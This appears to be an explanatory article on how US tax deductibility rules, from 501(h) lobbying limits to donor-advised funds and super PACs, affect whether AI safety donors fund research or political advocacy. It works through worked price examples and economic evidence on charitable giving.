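# How tax deductibility affects AI safety funding for research and politics

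## Research charities, advocacy groups and campaigns under US tax law

People in the United States can often deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but they cannot deduct gifts to lobbying groups, political committees or candidates. The rule applies to every cause, but some donors and writers argue that it has tilted AI safety funding toward research, because gifts for research get tax relief and gifts for politics do not. AI safety funding here means the philanthropic and political money that people give to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, excluding what AI companies spend on their own research.

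*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many of these donors read, supports its argument with spending and income figures. In 2025, single research charities took in tens of millions of dollars, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying and the AI industry spent more than $100 million. The post attributes the gap partly to cautious funders and partly to the law, under which foundations and similar institutions can hardly pay for lobbying and individuals who pay for it lose their deduction.

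A commenter under the post objected that the distinction between research and advocacy is not the same as the one between deductible and non-deductible donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade and PauseAI US are all charities that do advocacy, and donations to them are deductible. The commenter is right about the law, which limits how much the tax rule could explain.

Other countries have different rules. PauseAI tells its supporters that PauseAI Global, a campaign group with charity status in the Netherlands, can offer Dutch donors full tax benefits. France gives tax credits for political gifts as well as charitable ones.

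### Research, public education, lobbying and election work

Advocacy is any effort to change policy or opinion. US tax law restricts only two kinds, lobbying and election work. A charity may do most other advocacy as freely as it does research.

RAND, a think tank and a charity, received a 2025 grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, for research on AI policy. Public education means informing people about an issue without asking them to back a bill or a candidate. Anthropic's $20 million gift to the advocacy group Public First Action is an example. A company spokesperson told the news site Transformer, for its article *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, that Anthropic had given the money to educate the public on AI policy and had barred its use to influence federal elections. Many observers had expected it to pay for election advertising.

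Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counts an organization as lobbying if it contacts legislators or their staff about legislation (direct lobbying), urges the public to do so (grassroots lobbying), or advocates the adoption or rejection of a bill. The $310,000 came from the Action Fund of the Center for AI Safety, which works on chip export controls among other things. Election work supports or opposes candidates. Public First Action has ties to one political committee that backs Republicans, another that backs Democrats and a third that is bipartisan. It said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

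Work on a single policy can fall into all of these categories. The GAIN AI Act, for example, would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". A paper on whether such a rule would slow Chinese AI developers is research. Asking a senator to keep the bill in the annual defense package is direct lobbying, and asking readers to phone the senator is grassroots lobbying. An advertisement that thanks the senator by name a few weeks before an election is probably election work, even if it doesn't include the word "vote".

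A charity that urges the Commerce Department to refuse export licenses for a particular chip is not lobbying, because the IRS definition of legislation excludes the actions of executive, judicial and administrative bodies. This is a large exception for AI policy, since agencies decide much of it, including export licensing. Testimony given at a legislature's official request is usually not lobbying either.

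Courts have treated some general appeals to the public as lobbying even though they mentioned no specific bill. A charity that urges people to demand a legal halt to AI development might therefore be lobbying even if no one has drafted a bill.

Six legal vehicles matter for the argument.

| Vehicle | Gift deductible? | Lobbying | Election work | Cap on the gift | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
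| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | None | None | No |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Yes | 20% tax on any spending | None | None | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, on paying in | At most indirectly, through charities | None | None | No |
| 501(c)(4) group | No | Unlimited | Some, if not its primary activity | None | No |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | None | Yes |
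| Candidate's campaign | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited | $3,500 per election | Yes |

### Public charities and the 501(h) limit

A 501(c)(3) charity is named after a paragraph of the tax code. The ordinary kind, a public charity, gets its money from a range of sources. Gifts to it are deductible, although Bloomberg Government's *Do Tax Rules Still Favor Charity Over Social Welfare Donations?* (2025) notes that most taxpayers take a flat standard deduction instead of itemizing, and new rules trimmed the benefit for large donors from 2026.

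Congress and the Treasury limited charities' political activity in stages, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report. In 1919 the Treasury held that groups formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so gifts to them were not deductible. Congress limited lobbying by charities in 1934, apparently because it did not want deductible gifts to pay for it. In 1954 it banned charities from taking part in election campaigns, through a floor amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson.

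In 1983 Taxation With Representation of Washington argued before the Supreme Court that the lobbying limit violated its freedom of speech. The Court ruled against the group, holding that Congress had only declined to subsidize its speech, not prevented it. The Court also explained that the group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) organization and take deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3) charity. Many American causes have since worked through such pairs, one of which is the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund.

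By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS judges this case by case, without a fixed percentage, and considers volunteers' time as well as money. A public charity other than a church may instead file a one-page form to be covered by section 501(h), which Congress added in 1976. That section sets a dollar limit based on the charity's total spending on its exempt purposes that year. For a charity that spends $10 million, the limit is calculated as follows.

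| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total | | $650,000 |

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same result, $225,000 plus 5 percent of spending above $1.5 million. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity may use no more than a quarter of its allowance for grassroots lobbying, so the $10 million charity could spend up to $162,500 asking the public to contact legislators. A June 2026 paper from Political Law Briefing lists the same bands and one-quarter limit.

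If the charity spent $750,000 on lobbying, $100,000 over its limit, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $25,000. It would lose its exemption only if it normally spent more than 150 percent of the limit, which the IRS judges over four years.

The Action Fund, the largest AI safety lobbying group, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Under the formula, any charity with annual spending of $3.2 million could have spent roughly as much on lobbying, using deductible gifts. Charities as a group had therefore not reached the tax code's limit on lobbying, so that limit does not explain why safety lobbying was so small that year.

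Chung cites a 2012 estimate that less than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen the 501(h) test, although the IRS has described it in a letter as generally permitting "significantly more lobbying" than the default. The test particularly suits groups that rely on volunteers, because its formula counts only spending. It suits very large charities less well, because it caps lobbying spending at $1 million, which is 1 percent of the budget of an organization that spends $100 million a year. Congress never indexed that cap to inflation.

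The ban on election work has no exception for small amounts. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and owes a tax of 10 percent of what it spent, plus another 100 percent if it doesn't correct the spending in time. Charities can still do neutral work such as voter registration, candidate forums and voter guides. But the IRS treats a guide as possibly biased if it covers only the issues that matter to the organization, so a guide that covers only candidates' views on AI risk might count as intervention in the campaign.

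Public charities give the IRS the names of their large donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in the year. The public does not see those names.

### Private foundations

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that gets its money from one or a few donors, typically a family or a company. Gifts to it are also deductible, but it may not choose the 501(h) test. It owes a 20 percent tax on any lobbying expenditure, and another 100 percent if it does not correct the expenditure in time. Managers who knowingly agree to the spending can owe tax personally. In practice, foundations treat these taxes as a ban on lobbying. They must also disclose their donors to the public.

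Foundations can still fund much lobbying indirectly. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may give a public charity money for its general work, even if it knows that the charity lobbies. The foundation owes no tax if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, as long as nobody has earmarked the grant for that purpose. The IRS defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the money will be used for lobbying.

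A private foundation may also pay for a specific project that includes some lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, the foundation's grants for the project in a given year may not exceed the project's budget for everything except lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project on AI liability law and budgets $200,000 of it for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $800,000, and the charity must raise the other $200,000 elsewhere.

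A foundation may also give to a 501(c)(4) group, but on stricter terms. Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains that the grant must serve charitable purposes and may not pay for lobbying or voter registration. The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means looking into the group's record beforehand, signing a written agreement that rules out the forbidden uses, collecting reports on the spending and passing the details to the IRS. On these terms, a foundation could pay for a study by a group whose main work is lobbying, but not for the lobbying itself.

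### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which is called the sponsor. Fidelity's charitable arm is a large sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later, sometimes years later. By then the money legally belongs to the sponsor. This money, like money in a private foundation, is restricted money, meaning the donor has already received the tax relief and can no longer freely spend the money on politics.

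Donor-advised funds can in theory support a 501(c)(4) group. Under the U.S. Code (2014), any payment from a fund to an individual is a "taxable distribution", and so is a payment to an organization if its purpose is not charitable or the sponsor does not exercise expenditure responsibility. Ordinary grants to public charities are exempt. The sponsor pays the 20 percent tax, not the donor who recommended the grant (OpenJurist, *26 U.S.C. § 4966*).

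Most sponsors have good reason to refuse grants to 501(c)(4) groups. A grant to a public charity takes almost no paperwork, while a grant to a 501(c)(4) group requires an inquiry, a contract and reports, and leaves the sponsor with the tax risk. It still cannot pay for the lobbying that probably drew the donor to the group. A spokesperson for Fidelity's fund has said that its grants "cannot be used for lobbying, political activity, or for other impermissible purposes". But the same fund has paid a 501(c)(4) group, and the statement appeared in a story about that payment, the Washington Examiner's *Major charity raises legal questions by funding pro-Harris dark money operation*.

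Despite these restrictions, money from donor-advised funds still reaches advocacy through 501(c)(3) charities. *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving* (2025) found that the funds' sponsors gave to politically engaged charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other sources of charitable money. The study counted charities as politically engaged if they lobbied or had an affiliate that supported campaigns. Because sponsors are public charities, the account holders' names stay out of public filings.

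### 501(c)(4) groups

A 501(c)(4) group, which the tax code calls a social welfare organization, pays no income tax on the gifts it receives. Its donors get no charitable deduction, but the IRS lets it lobby without limit on matters within its purpose, even as its primary activity. A business can sometimes deduct the dues it pays to such a group as a business expense, but not the share that goes to lobbying or politics.

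A 501(c)(4) social welfare group may also do election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. The limit is uncertain. *Examining the Landscape of § 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* (Aprill, 2019) notes that the IRS has never officially defined "primary activity", and that many advisers tell groups they may devote up to 49 percent of their activities to campaigns. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finished them, and Congress has since used spending bills to stop it from writing new ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court, ruling on a different kind of 501(c)(4) organization, preferred a test that might be stricter, though Chung thinks the difference may not matter.

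Organizations in older causes that raise both deductible and non-deductible donations divide their budgets in different ways. According to Lincoln Quirk's *Dollars in political giving are less fungible*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 501(c)(4) arm accounts for about 80 percent of the National Rifle Association's combined budget, 40 percent of the American Civil Liberties Union's and 15 percent of Planned Parenthood's. Because all three face the same tax rules, the spread suggests that the division depends heavily on strategy, though three organizations are too few to be strong evidence.

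Privacy also attracts donors to 501(c)(4) groups. Since 2020 these groups have had to report the amounts of large gifts to the IRS but not the donors' names, although they must keep the names on file. If a group pays for election work, voters may never learn who funded it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action for this lack of disclosure and contrasts it with its chief opponent, the industry-backed Leading the Future, which discloses all its donors.

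### Super PACs and campaigns

Leading the Future has to disclose its donors because it is a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The money mostly buys advertising. Gifts to a super PAC are not deductible, and the IRS's *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations* states the same rule for all political organizations. An ordinary PAC may give to candidates directly, but an individual may give it at most $5,000 a year.

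Money given directly to a candidate's campaign is called hard money, and the law caps it. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give each candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the most a person could give one candidate was $7,000, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). A campaign can spend this money on staff, events or whatever else it thinks will win votes. It also gets the lowest advertising rates before an election, while Quirk estimates that a super PAC pays two to three times as much for the same slot at peak times.

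Gifts to super PACs and campaigns are public record, which is a real drawback for some AI safety donors. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* discusses the concern that a recorded gift to a politician could later hurt the donor's chances of getting a government job. A policy researcher in Washington might be willing to give $7,000 but not to have the gift on record. That person would avoid campaigns even if the gift were fully deductible, so it is hard to attribute a preference for research charities to tax.

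## What a gift costs the donor, and what theory predicts

Economists treat tax relief on gifts as a discount. The tax price of a gift is what it costs the donor, after tax relief, for the recipient to get one more dollar. If each dollar given lowers the donor's tax by *t* dollars, the tax price is

*p* = 1 − *t*

A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to a research charity pays 65 cents for every dollar the charity receives. Cash gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, super PACs and campaigns don't reduce the donor's tax, so each dollar given costs the donor a full dollar.

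Some employers match their employees' gifts to charity. If the employer adds *m* dollars for each dollar the employee gives, the charity receives 1 + *m* dollars and the employee still deducts only their own dollar. The price becomes

*p* = (1 − *t*)/(1 + *m*)

### The 2026 deduction rules

The value of *t* depends first on whether the donor itemizes, which means listing deductible expenses instead of taking the flat standard deduction. For 2026 the standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026). Only 9 percent of taxpayers itemized in 2023, but the share was 52 percent among those with incomes between $500,000 and $1 million, and 83 percent among those with $5 million or more.

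Since the start of 2026, people who do not itemize can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, according to a summary of the 2025 tax law by Republican staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2025). Gifts to donor-advised funds do not count.

The same law reduced the deduction for donors in the top tax bracket in two ways. The top income tax rate is 37 percent, and in 2026 it applies to taxable income above $640,600 for a single person and $768,700 for a couple. Donors in that bracket used to save 37 cents per dollar deducted. One change in the law removes 2/37 of their itemized deductions, so each dollar now saves 35 cents (37 × 35/37). In the Congressional Research Service's example, a couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of deductions loses $5,405 of those deductions and pays $2,000 more in tax.

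The law also set a floor, so itemizers can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 0.5 percent of their "contribution base". Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) defines this as adjusted gross income (income before itemized deductions) with a small adjustment for business losses. The floor applies to the year's total gifts, so an engineer who already gives a large sum to a church or a university may have passed it before giving anything to AI safety.

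Donors can also deduct gifts only up to certain percentages of their adjusted gross income each year. The IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025) lists these limits, and the 2025 law made the 60 percent limit permanent.

| Type of gift | To a public charity or donor-advised fund | To a typical private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60% | 30% |
| Stock held for more than a year | 30% | 20% |

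Donors whose gifts exceed a ceiling can carry the excess forward and deduct it over the next five years. They can carry forward the amount lost to the floor only from a year in which their gifts exceeded a ceiling, according to the Senate Finance Committee summary. Most donors whose gifts fall between the floor and the ceiling therefore lose that part of the deduction permanently.

### A $1 million cash gift

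The forum post that urges donors to stop funding safety research gives the example of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million in cash to a charity. The donor can't deduct the first $25,000 (the floor of 0.5 percent of income), which leaves $975,000 to deduct. At 35 percent, the deduction saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750.

The post suggests giving that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group instead. This non-deductible gift is the equal-cost gift, because it leaves the donor exactly as well off as the deductible one. The group receives less than the charity would have, so each dollar must do about 1.52 times as much good to match the charity's result. This break-even ratio is $1,000,000/$658,750. A donor who thinks a dollar of lobbying does twice as much good as a dollar of research should give to the lobbying group despite losing the deduction. If the donor thinks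 it does only 1.3 times as much, the charity is the better choice.

The figure applies to a donor who would itemize anyway. A single donor with no other deductions would give up the standard deduction, worth $5,957 at the 37 percent rate, and the ratio would fall slightly to 1.50. If the donor would itemize anyway and lived in a state that taxed income at 10 percent and allowed the whole gift as a deduction, the cost would fall to $558,750 and the ratio would rise to 1.79.

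The floor makes small gifts relatively expensive. For a donor with income *Y* who gives *G*, with *G* above the floor, the average price is 1 − *t*(1 − 0.005*Y*/*G*). At an income of $5 million, the average price varies with the size of the gift as follows.

| Cash gift | Deductible part | Tax saved | Cost to donor | Average price | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
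| $50,000 | $25,000 | $8,750 | $41,250 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| $100,000 | $75,000 | $26,250 | $73,750 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| $1,000,000 | $975,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 0.66 | 1.52 |

The marginal price, meaning the price of the next dollar, does not change in this way. It is 1 up to the floor and 0.65 above it. The marginal price is the right guide for a donor who wants to move only part of a gift, while the average price is the right guide for moving all of it. If the $5 million earner cuts the gift to the charity from $1 million to $900,000, the tax saving falls by $35,000, which leaves $65,000 for a lobbying group. The break-even ratio for that move is 1/0.65, or 1.54, because the donor cannot deduct the floor amount either way.

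In the post's second case, an Anthropic engineer earns $3 million and gives $15,000. That only equals the floor, so the engineer can deduct nothing and both kinds of gift cost the same. Foster Garvey's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act, H.R. 1* (2025) gives a similar example of a couple with $5 million of income whose $22,500 in gifts is below their $25,000 floor.

The engineer can avoid this result by combining several years' gifts. Giving $60,000 once every four years instead of $15,000 a year would make $45,000 deductible and save $15,750. A donor-advised fund makes this easy, since the engineer could pay in $60,000 at once and still recommend a $15,000 grant to a charity each year. Donors on lower incomes have a similar reason to bunch their gifts. For example, a single person who earns $200,000 might have a marginal tax rate of 24 percent and $6,000 of other deductible expenses. A $20,000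 gift would raise that person's total deductions from the standard $16,100 to $25,000, which saves $2,136, or about 11 cents per dollar given. Any further gift that year would save the full 24 cents per dollar.

### Gifts of stock

Many people who work in AI hold shares that cost them almost nothing and are now worth a great deal. If they sold the shares, they would owe capital gains tax on the increase, at a top federal rate of 23.8 percent (20 percent on long-term gains plus a 3.8 percent tax on investment income). Giving the shares away can avoid this tax, depending on who receives them.

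A donor who gives a public charity stock held for more than a year can generally deduct its full market value, and neither the donor nor the charity pays tax on the gain. Suppose the $5 million earner gives $1 million of stock that cost them nothing (a basis of zero). Selling the stock would have brought in $762,000 after tax. The deduction saves $341,250, so the donor is $420,750 worse off than if they had sold the stock and kept the money. The price of giving another dollar of stock is 1 − 0.35 − 0.238 = $0.412.

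*Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare Political* (Colvin, 2017), an analysis written in 2004, explains that a 501(c)(4) group that receives the same stock takes over the donor's basis. The donor owes no capital gains tax, and the group can usually sell the shares tax-free. Each dollar of stock therefore costs the donor 76.2 cents, and the equal-cost gift is $420,750/0.762, or about $552,000 of stock. Both gifts avoid the capital gains tax, but the break-even ratio is 1.81, higher than for cash, because the charity's donor also gets a deduction based on the full $1 million, which is more than the stock would have been worth to them after tax.

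Gifts to political committees get worse tax treatment. Section 84 of the tax code (reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 84 Transfer of appreciated property to political organizations*) treats anyone who gives a committee appreciated property as having sold it at market value. The donor owes the capital gains tax, so each dollar given costs a full dollar. For the same cost as the charitable gift, the donor can give a committee only $420,750. To match the charity, a super PAC must therefore do 2.38 times as much good with each dollar.

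These stock figures are for a donor who would otherwise have sold the shares. A donor who planned to hold them until death, when the tax on the gain generally disappears, saves no capital gains tax by giving them away, so the ratio between a charity and a 501(c)(4) group falls back to 1.52.

A 501(c)(4) group can lose part of its advantage if it does election work. It owes tax at the corporate rate on its political spending or its net investment income for the year, whichever is less, and the gain on donated stock counts as investment income. Political spending here means spending to influence elections or appointments to office, not lobbying for bills. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare* (2016) recommends that the group avoid the tax by receiving and selling the stock in the year before it spends money on politics.

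Colvin's example shows how much these results depend on tax rates. He considered a donor with $100,000 of zero-basis stock and a group that would spend the whole gift on elections in the same year. At 2004 rates, the group kept $65,000 if the donor gave the stock and $85,000 if the donor sold it first and gave the proceeds. Congress has since cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, while the top rate on capital gains has risen. The group would now keep $79,000 from the stock or $76,200 from the proceeds, so for a top-bracket donor, giving the stock is slightly better even if the group spends the gift on elections that year.

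The different tax treatment of 501(c)(4) groups and political committees has drawn criticism. The Tax Policy Center's *Congress Could End Tax Breaks for Gifts to Non-Profits with Political Agendas* gives the example of Barre Seid, a businessman who gave stock to a politically active trust without paying capital gains tax. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, the *End Tax Breaks for Dark Money Act*, would have extended the rule for political committees to certain tax-exempt groups. For a top-bracket donor with zero-basis stock, that would have raised the price of each dollar given to an affected 501(c)(4) group from 76 cents to a dollar.

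Some stock gifts to charities bring little or no deduction. If the donor has held the shares for a year or less, the deduction is generally limited to the shares' basis. The same limit applies to gifts of unlisted shares to a typical private foundation. An employee who has held zero-basis shares in a private AI company for more than a year could deduct their full value if they went to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, but nothing if they went to a family foundation.

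### Employer matches

A match can lower the price of giving by more than the deduction does. For a top-bracket donor, a charitable dollar costs 65 cents with the deduction alone, 50 cents with a 1:1 match alone, and 32.5 cents with both. A match of *m* dollars per dollar given produces the same price as a rebate when *m* = *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the gift that the donor gets back (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*). For *r* = 0.35, the equivalent match is 54 cents per dollar, and any larger match lowers the price by more than the deduction does.

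The forum post lists corporate matching programs among the funding sources that largely cannot support 501(c)(4) groups. The table below adds a 1:1 match to the $1 million example. It covers only federal tax and assumes the stock has a basis of zero.

| Gift to the charity | Charity receives | Cost to donor | Break-even ratio, 501(c)(4) group | Break-even ratio, super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,000,000 | $658,750 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
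| Stock | $1,000,000 | $420,750 | 1.81 | 2.38 |
| Cash with 1:1 match | $2,000,000 | $658,750 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Stock with 1:1 match | $2,000,000 | $420,750 | 3.62 | 4.75 |

Few employers would match $1 million, and a cap of $10,000 a year is more realistic. With that cap, the engineer's $15,000 gift still earns no deduction, but the charity receives $25,000. Each dollar the lobbying group receives must therefore do 1.67 times as much good as a dollar the charity receives for the two gifts to do equal good. The engineer could also give $10,000 to the charity, which would secure the whole match, and the other $5,000 to the lobbying group without paying more tax.

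Employer matches make it harder to tell how much deductibility affects giving. A group's charitable status makes it eligible for matches, but employers choose to offer them, and they would not automatically end if Congress abolished the deduction. A donor who picks a research charity to get a match is responding to a company's policy rather than to the deduction.

Some donors also argue that people should compare their discount on charitable gifts with other donors'. Suppose two people each make a gift that costs them $10,000 after tax. Each dollar given to charity costs the first person 32.5 cents and the second a full dollar. If the first funds lobbying and the second funds research, each activity gets $10,000. If they swap, lobbying still gets $10,000 but research gets about $30,800. On this view, a donor with an ordinary deduction and no match may be well placed to fund politics, even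 though the tax rules favor charity for that donor too.

### How donors respond to a price gap

These ratios show what the tax rules do to a donor's budget. How much money the rules move depends on how donors respond, which economists measure with two elasticities. The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in one kind of giving when its own price rises by one percent. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change when the price of another kind rises by one percent. The claim that deductibility has drawn money away from politics is mainly about the cross-price elasticity, because it requires that people would give more to politics if charity cost them more.

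Gifts to charity could be very sensitive to price without the deduction drawing money away from politics. Suppose a donor always spends $650 of their own money on research and $100 on politics. The research charity receives $1,000 with the deduction and $650 without it. The deduction raises research funding by 54 percent and shifts the overall split toward research, but politics gets $100 in both cases. The own-price elasticity is −1 and the cross-price elasticity is zero.

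A donor who gives everything to whichever cause does more good per dollar of personal cost might switch all their giving from politics to research because of the deduction. At a price of 65 cents per research dollar, this happens only if they think a political dollar does between 1 and 1.54 times as much good as a research dollar. Below that range they fund research with or without the deduction, and above it they fund politics either way. The forum post argues that political money is worth much more than research money at present, and a donor who fully accepted that would have little reason to care about the deduction.

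The cross-price elasticity could even be negative. A donor might fund research partly to supply lobbyists with evidence, so cheaper research would make lobbying more attractive too. The deduction also leaves the donor with more money. The $5 million earner who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in taxes and could give all of it to a 501(c)(4) group. Economists call this the income effect, and it counteracts the incentive to shift money from lobbying to research when research becomes cheaper.

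Most real donors probably fall between these cases. A standard measure of their responsiveness is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two kinds of giving when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. At a charitable price of 65 cents, the deduction multiplies the ratio of research money to political money by 1.54 if the elasticity is 1, by 2.4 if it is 2, and by 8.6 if it is 5. For the price gap alone to turn an even split into a hundredfold difference, the elasticity would have to be about 11. Donors would then have to see research and politics as nearly interchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with how strongly people in the field disagree about their relative value.

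A price gap might move little money for other reasons, too. Donors may keep separate mental budgets for charity and politics. Someone who has given a candidate the legal maximum of $7,000 cannot give that campaign more. Others avoid political gifts because they do not want their names on a public list. The form of the discount may also matter. Clochard and colleagues found that people in experiments respond more strongly to matches than to equivalent rebates. For example, a 50 percent rebate on a $100 gift and a 1:1 match on a $50 gift both leave the donor paying $50 and the charity receiving $100.

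### Price and restriction

The tax price applies only to money the donor still owns, so it does not apply to restricted money. Someone who paid $1 million into a donor-advised fund in 2025 and decided in 2026 that politics was ten times as valuable could not use the fund for political gifts, even by paying back the tax saving. Any political gift would have to come from money outside the fund.

Taxes on a private foundation's lobbying act as a restriction rather than a price. The foundation owes a 20 percent tax on the spending and a further tax if it does not correct it, so it cannot simply pay the 20 percent and carry on, however valuable it thinks the lobbying is. The 20 percent tax alone would make a dollar of lobbying cost $1.20, a smaller penalty than an individual faces by giving up a 35 percent deduction.

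The deduction gives people a reason to commit money early, which restricts how it can be used later. Suppose an employee earns $5 million in a year when they sell company stock and expects to earn $200,000 a year afterwards. A $1 million cash gift in the high-income year saves $341,250 in tax. If the employee waits a year, the 60 percent ceiling limits the deduction to $120,000 a year, and the unused part carries over for only five more years. Each dollar deducted would also save less, because the employee would be in lower tax brackets. An employee who has not yet chosen a cause can secure the larger deduction now by giving to a donor-advised fund, but that money can't be used for politics later.

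The 2025 law strengthened this incentive for a few months. In October 2025, a tax lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government called that year the best for charitable gifts, because the floor and the 35 percent cap had not yet taken effect. He suggested that taxpayers unsure which organizations to support might put money into donor-advised funds. Donors who did so could still choose among charities later, but could no longer spend that money on politics.

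### Predictions by type of donor

If deductibility drives the tilt toward research, the tilt should be strongest among people for whom the price gap is largest. The following table shows what giving one more dollar in cash costs the donor, without a match. It assumes a 24 percent tax rate for the non-itemizer and the top bracket for the other US taxpayers.

| Donor | Next dollar to a charity | Next dollar to a 501(c)(4) group | Predicted effect of the deduction |
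|---|---|---|---|
| Itemizer above the floor | $0.65 | $1 | Tilt toward charity |
| Itemizer below the floor | $1 | $1 | None, unless the donor bunches gifts |
| Non-itemizer | $0.76 up to the limit, then $1 | $1 | None above $1,000, or $2,000 for a couple |
| Donor above the income ceiling | $0.65 to $1, depending on later income | $1 | Weak or none |
| Foreign donor without US income | $1, before any relief at home | $1 | None from US income tax |
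| Private foundation | $1 | $1 for charitable work, lobbying ruled out | None on money it already holds |

The simplest comparison is with donors who don't itemize. As Bloomberg Government notes, once they have used their small deduction, they can give to a 501(c)(4) group without losing any tax benefit. If they share other donors' views on AI but give a larger share to politics, price is a plausible reason. If they favor research just as heavily, something other than price explains that preference. Some non-itemizers have high incomes. The Congressional Research Service projects that only 32 percent of people in the top 1 percent will itemize in 2026, although anyone in that group who made a very large charitable gift would normally itemize.

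The income ceiling matters most to people who are rich in stock but have little taxable income. A founder with $10 million of income who gives away $100 million of shares every year can deduct at most $3 million of that a year, and will never use most of the carryover. Past the ceiling, giving another share costs the founder the same whether it goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4) group, since neither gift triggers capital gains tax. Giving stock to a super PAC does trigger it. Tax could therefore explain why such a founder avoids super PACs, but not why they prefer research charities to lobbying groups.

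Foreign nationals may not give to candidates, as a statement in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Committee Republicans Take Aim at Foreign Funding Influencing U.S. Elections and Policy* points out, but they can give to tax-exempt organizations. Someone in London with no US income gets no US deduction for either kind of gift, so a preference for research would have to come from British tax rules, the election ban or the donor's own judgment. An AI researcher who lives in California on a work visa can pay US tax and deduct charitable gifts like a citizen, but cannot give to a campaign. Americans generally cannot deduct direct gifts to foreign charities, apart from some in Canada, Mexico and Israel, so a direct gift to a British research institute costs them as much as a gift of the same size to an American lobbying group.

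A change in the deduction would alter how much people give to foundations from then on, but the money foundations already hold would stay restricted. Even if Congress abolished the deduction, existing foundations could keep favoring research in their grants until their endowments ran out.

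## Tax and experimental evidence on how much people give

Economists have written more than 100 papers on how donors respond to the tax price, and they still disagree. Most of the papers express this response as an own-price elasticity. At the benchmark of −1, donors spend the same amount of their own money on charity with or without the deduction. If the elasticity is closer to zero, they keep part of the tax saving. If it is more negative than −1, they give the whole saving to charity and add more of their own money.

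### The 2017 US tax law

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 made the largest change to Americans' tax incentives for giving since 1986. It nearly doubled the standard deduction, from $12,700 to $24,000 for a couple, and capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. As a result, about 20 percent of taxpayers stopped itemizing and lost the federal deduction for their gifts.

The law also helped economists separate the effect of the price of giving from the effect of income. Earlier US studies mostly relied on differences in tax rates, which are usually small and depend on income. Someone who gets a raise may enter a higher bracket, where giving costs less after tax, so it is hard to tell whether the raise or the lower price made them give more. In 2018, the price of giving rose sharply even for many people whose income and tax rate had barely changed.

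Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024) studied the law in *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, using survey data collected from the same Americans every two years. Unlike tax returns, the survey includes gifts by people who don't itemize. The economists used each person's 2016 finances, excluding gifts, to calculate whether that person would itemize in 2018 under the old law and under the new one. Of the 4,232 people in the sample, 882 would have itemized only under the old law. The economists compared the change in these 882 people's giving with the change in everyone else's, adjusting for income and tax rates.

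Giving by those 882 people fell by an average of $366 a year relative to the comparison group. Not all of them stopped itemizing, and the estimated drop for those who did was about $880. Around 23 million fewer taxpayers claimed a charitable deduction after the law, so the total loss was about $20 billion a year. National giving in 2018 was $21 billion below its earlier trend, and the law could account for nearly all of that shortfall. Han and colleagues found no similar drop when they ran the same comparison on years before the law changed.

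These figures imply an elasticity of about −0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to −1.4. At −0.8, charities lost less than the Treasury gained by no longer subsidizing the gifts.

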